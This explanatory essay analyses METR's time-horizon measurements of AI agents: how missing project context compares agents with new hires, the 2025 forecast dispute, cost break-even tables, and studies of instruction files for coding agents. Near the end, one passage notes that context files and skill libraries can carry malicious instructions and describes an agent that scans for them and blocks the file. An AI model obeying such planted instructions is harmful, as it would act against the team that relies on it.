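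Agents also have weaknesses that context would not fix. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A newcomer who didn't know what METR's researchers need might also design poor evaluations, but judging a philosophical argument takes little knowledge of METR. The article suggests another explanation, that training by trial and error works best when a program can check the answer.

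Success rates for people and agents are hard to compare. METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts on the main set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues' method for calculating a model's time horizon gives the contractors about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Today's agents passed that figure long ago, but Kwa and colleagues consider it artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. A new hire who gets stuck would normally keep trying or ask for help.

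An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that repeatedly gives an agent the same kinds of work could learn which kinds it does reliably, much as a manager learns a new employee's strengths.

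The biggest difference between a memoryless agent and a new hire appears after the first day, because the agent doesn't improve with experience. Employers tolerate a new hire's slow start because the person will improve.

### How much a score overstates

Insiders were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on METR's short repairs, but the ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer. The table converts horizons from contractor time to insider time, using the three assumptions about outsiders from the comparison of maintainers and contractors. The conversion applies only to work that depends on context as much as those repairs did.

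| Horizon in contractor time | If outsiders need 80 extra minutes | If they need 70 extra minutes, then 2.1 times as long | If they take 12.4 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | None | None | 5 minutes |
| 214 minutes (GPT-5) | 2 hours 14 minutes | About 70 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 hours | About 2 hours | 26 minutes |
| 40 hours | 38 hours 40 minutes | About 18 hours | 3 hours 14 minutes |

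"None" means even the smallest repair would take an outsider longer than the agent's horizon, so the agent would fail at it more than half the time.

If the extra time is fixed, lack of context was a severe handicap for the agents of early 2025 and is a minor one at a horizon of 40 hours. If lack of context instead multiplies the time by a constant, the handicap is just as severe now, but that assumption fits METR's repairs worst. In the first two versions, horizons also grow 16- or 17-fold in insider time between GPT-5 and a 40-hour horizon, compared with 11-fold in contractor time.

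A long time horizon does not mean that a team can hand an agent every task shorter than that horizon. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer.

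The score needs no correction for context when nobody on the team has that context, either because the person who wrote the program has left or because the work is new to everyone.

### The forecast dispute of 2025

In METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that agents would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, around mid-2029 if the trend since 2019 continued. In spring 2025, readers disagreed about how much the context gap should delay that date.

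One sceptical estimate divided agents' time horizons by 10 to account for missing context, roughly the middle of the range from 5 to 18, and by another 5 to require a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Agents would then need horizons 50 times as long to do the same work for an established team. That is 5.6 doublings, which adds about 40 months to the forecast at seven months per doubling.

Others accepted the correction for reliability but objected to the factor of 10, which came from jobs that insiders finished in minutes. They expected a month-long project to take someone without context about two months, or perhaps six in an especially difficult field. Missing context would then add about one doubling, or seven months, to the delay. With a factor of 2 for context and 5 for reliability, the total delay is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. They also agreed that missing context would make agents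 with horizons of 8 to 32 hours much less useful. The sceptics conceded that the ratio should fall on longer tasks but were unsure by how much.

A more optimistic argument also started from the gap between insiders and outsiders. People take weeks to absorb a project's chat threads, emails, plans and old bug reports. A model can read them very quickly, but the harnesses of the time seldom supplied them. On this argument, once harnesses did, agents should gain most of what people gain from onboarding, so their time horizons would jump and then keep rising smoothly. Two obstacles were that organisations store this material in forms meant for people and that giving agents access to it creates security risks.

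Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. METR wrote in January 2026 that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. That month, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Faisal (2026), reporting on METR's November update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

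At that pace, the 5.6 doublings in the sceptical estimate take 20 months instead of 40, and the 3.3 doublings in the milder one take 12. A horizon of 40 hours is about two doublings, or seven to eight months, short of 167 hours. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from o1, halving every horizon delayed the one-month mark by only 0.6 years, but doubling the time between doublings delayed it by 4.8 years.

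METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and notes that it could change the doubling time.

The optimists were right about faster progress, but that doesn't settle the dispute about context. The original forecast used tasks that need little context, and the later gains came without anyone giving the agents a team's emails or chat threads, so those gains aren't evidence for the optimists' explanation.

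Data from inside AI companies suggest that a large gap remains between benchmarks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results to estimate their horizons at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Both ratios are larger than any between METR's contractors and maintainers, even though METR's ratios came from tasks that take insiders only minutes, where missing context should matter most. Missing context alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison is indirect, because Naam converted the index scores into horizons instead of using measured ones.

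### Why METR chose one month

One reason Kwa and colleagues gave for treating one month as a threshold came from Richard Ngo. He had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month to do a task would also be better than them at work such as building large software applications and founding startups.

The other reason is that new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce something of value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a workplace as an employee does. It could then also do work that depends on context. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that onboarding takes anywhere from a few weeks to over a year, so one month is a rough figure.

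Doing a month of self-contained work is very different from learning a workplace, where a newcomer has to find out which documents are out of date, whom to ask and which rules people ignore. METR's January note says that most months-long human work involves collaboration, while METR's tasks do not. It adds that a three-year time horizon would not show whether an AI could work alone for three years or only with a manager's regular feedback, because none of METR's tasks involve repeated exchanges between an agent and a person.

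The agent also needs access to what an employee would see and hear. In 2025, Epoch AI illustrated this with email. A model can write a reasonable reply, but it lacks information such as whether the recipient is interested in a job offer or what two people agreed when they last talked about a project. Access to a calendar provides some of this information. Learning what people said in person would require recording their conversations, which raises privacy and security problems.

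Finally, the agent has to keep what it learns. A long horizon may let an agent acquire context, but without memory it has to do so again for every task. Suppose an agent can learn a workplace with a month's worth of effort. If the harness then deletes everything it learned, the agent must spend another month's worth before its next task, even if that task is a five-minute fix.

Reliability also falls if the agent has to learn before it can work. Assuming the usual fivefold gap between 80% and 50% horizons, an agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would succeed about 45% of the time at a task that took a month of learning and a week of work, and about 35% of the time if the work also took a month. These figures treat the learning as part of one long task. The agent would succeed more often if it could learn once, have someone check what it had learned, and then start on the work.

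Agents usually work several times faster than people, so they may need less than a month to learn what a person learns in a month. An agent could read years of documents overnight, but it would still have to wait for colleagues to answer its questions.

### Paying for context once or every time

An agent with a much shorter horizon can still be useful if it can recover enough context for each task. Whether this costs less than training a person depends on how many tasks there are.

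Suppose a newcomer spends 80 minutes learning a project and then 20 minutes on each task, while a memoryless agent needs 25 minutes per task, including rereading the project.

| Tasks completed | 1 | 5 | 16 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, total minutes | 100 | 180 | 400 | 1,080 |
| Memoryless agent, total minutes | 25 | 125 | 400 | 1,250 |

If a newcomer spends 80 minutes learning a project and then 20 minutes on each task, while an agent spends 25 minutes on each task, their total times are equal after 16 tasks, and the newcomer's total is lower from then on. In general, the totals are equal after *C*/(*a* − *p*) tasks, where *C* is the time the newcomer spends learning the project, *p* is the newcomer's time per task after that, and *a* is the agent's time per task. If the agent needs 21 minutes per task, this takes 80 tasks, and if it needs 40, it takes four. If the agent needs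 20 minutes or less, the newcomer's total is always higher.

A month of onboarding would move the meeting point to about 2,000 tasks, or five months of work including the onboarding. But an agent would probably take longer to reread a project that takes a person a month to learn, so the five-minute difference is unlikely to stay the same.

These figures also assume that the newcomer does not get faster after the first 80 minutes. If the newcomer's task time starts at 20 minutes and follows the power law of practice with the clerk's exponent of 0.322, their total time is lower than the agent's from the eighth task on. Frequent changes of project favor the agent. A consultant who moves to a new client after every ten tasks spends the 80 minutes each time and averages 28 minutes per task, so the agent remains faster.

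Agent minutes usually cost much less than human minutes. Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. If an agent minute costs a tenth of a human minute, 25 agent minutes cost as much as 2.5 human minutes, and the newcomer never becomes cheaper than the agent.

Someone still has to review the agent's work and fix its failures. If a review takes 3.5 minutes, as it did for METR's maintainers, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a person spends an average of 7.5 minutes per task, 3.5 on review and 4 on redoing failed work. With the agent's own cost included, the total is equivalent to 10 human minutes per task, half the 20 minutes the newcomer would need alone. In this example, the agent is worth using only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time.

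But a reviewer who works that quickly already knows the project, so someone still had to spend the 80 minutes learning it. The agent reduces the work in each task, but the team still needs someone who has the context. If a team replaced all its insiders with memoryless agents, it would lose the people who could spot a plausible but wrong fix.

### Putting context in writing

Reading good notes should take an agent less time than working everything out again from the code. Teams have therefore begun to write instruction files for agents, and two evaluations from 2026 examined whether these files help.

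Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran several coding agents on two sets of programming tasks and found that instruction files did not significantly improve the agents' results. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they tested more thoroughly and explored more of the code.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared ways of giving two agents information about real projects. One gave the agent the whole file at the start, and another gave only a hint about where to find relevant pages. Khatri removed the project's own instruction file in every case, so the agent received only the information under test. An earlier study reported that OpenAI's Codex agents took less time and processed less text with context files, but it did not control for how the agents received them. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)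 lists both 2026 evaluations as null or conflicting results.

Written context may still help agents despite these results. One of the two task sets that Gloaguen and colleagues used was SWE-bench. Its tasks come with a description and automatic tests, and models have probably seen much of its open-source code in training. A context file has more to add in a private project with undocumented habits. The file's contents also matter. In the computation tests by Cheng and colleagues, agents learned far more from an explanation with working code than from the bare answer. An instruction to run all the tests makes an agent more careful, but the agent won't learn from it why a program waits two seconds before contacting a supplier.

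A more direct test would repeat METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors. The maintainers could write a page of notes about the program, and researchers could then time new contractors and run agents on the same repairs, with and without the notes. If the notes cut a contractor's time from 81 minutes to 20, most of the missing context would be easy to write down. If the notes helped the contractors but not the agents, the agents would have trouble using what they read.

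Some teams also keep a skill library, a collection of written procedures that the harness can load when a task needs them. Like any documentation, these go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports three inconsistent counts in the introduction to one such library and recommends maintaining context files as carefully as a system's configuration. Files can also contain malicious instructions. Hermes, one of the agents in *Harness Engineering*, scans each file for signs of them and blocks the whole file if it finds any, so a false alarm could keep the agent from using anything in the file.

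Writing notes also takes insiders' time. A maintainer who would need ten minutes to explain a five-minute fix saves time by making the fix instead. A general note that takes an hour to write and saves five minutes per task saves as much time as it took to write after 12 tasks. If the project changes enough to need a new note after every ten tasks, each note saves only 50 minutes.
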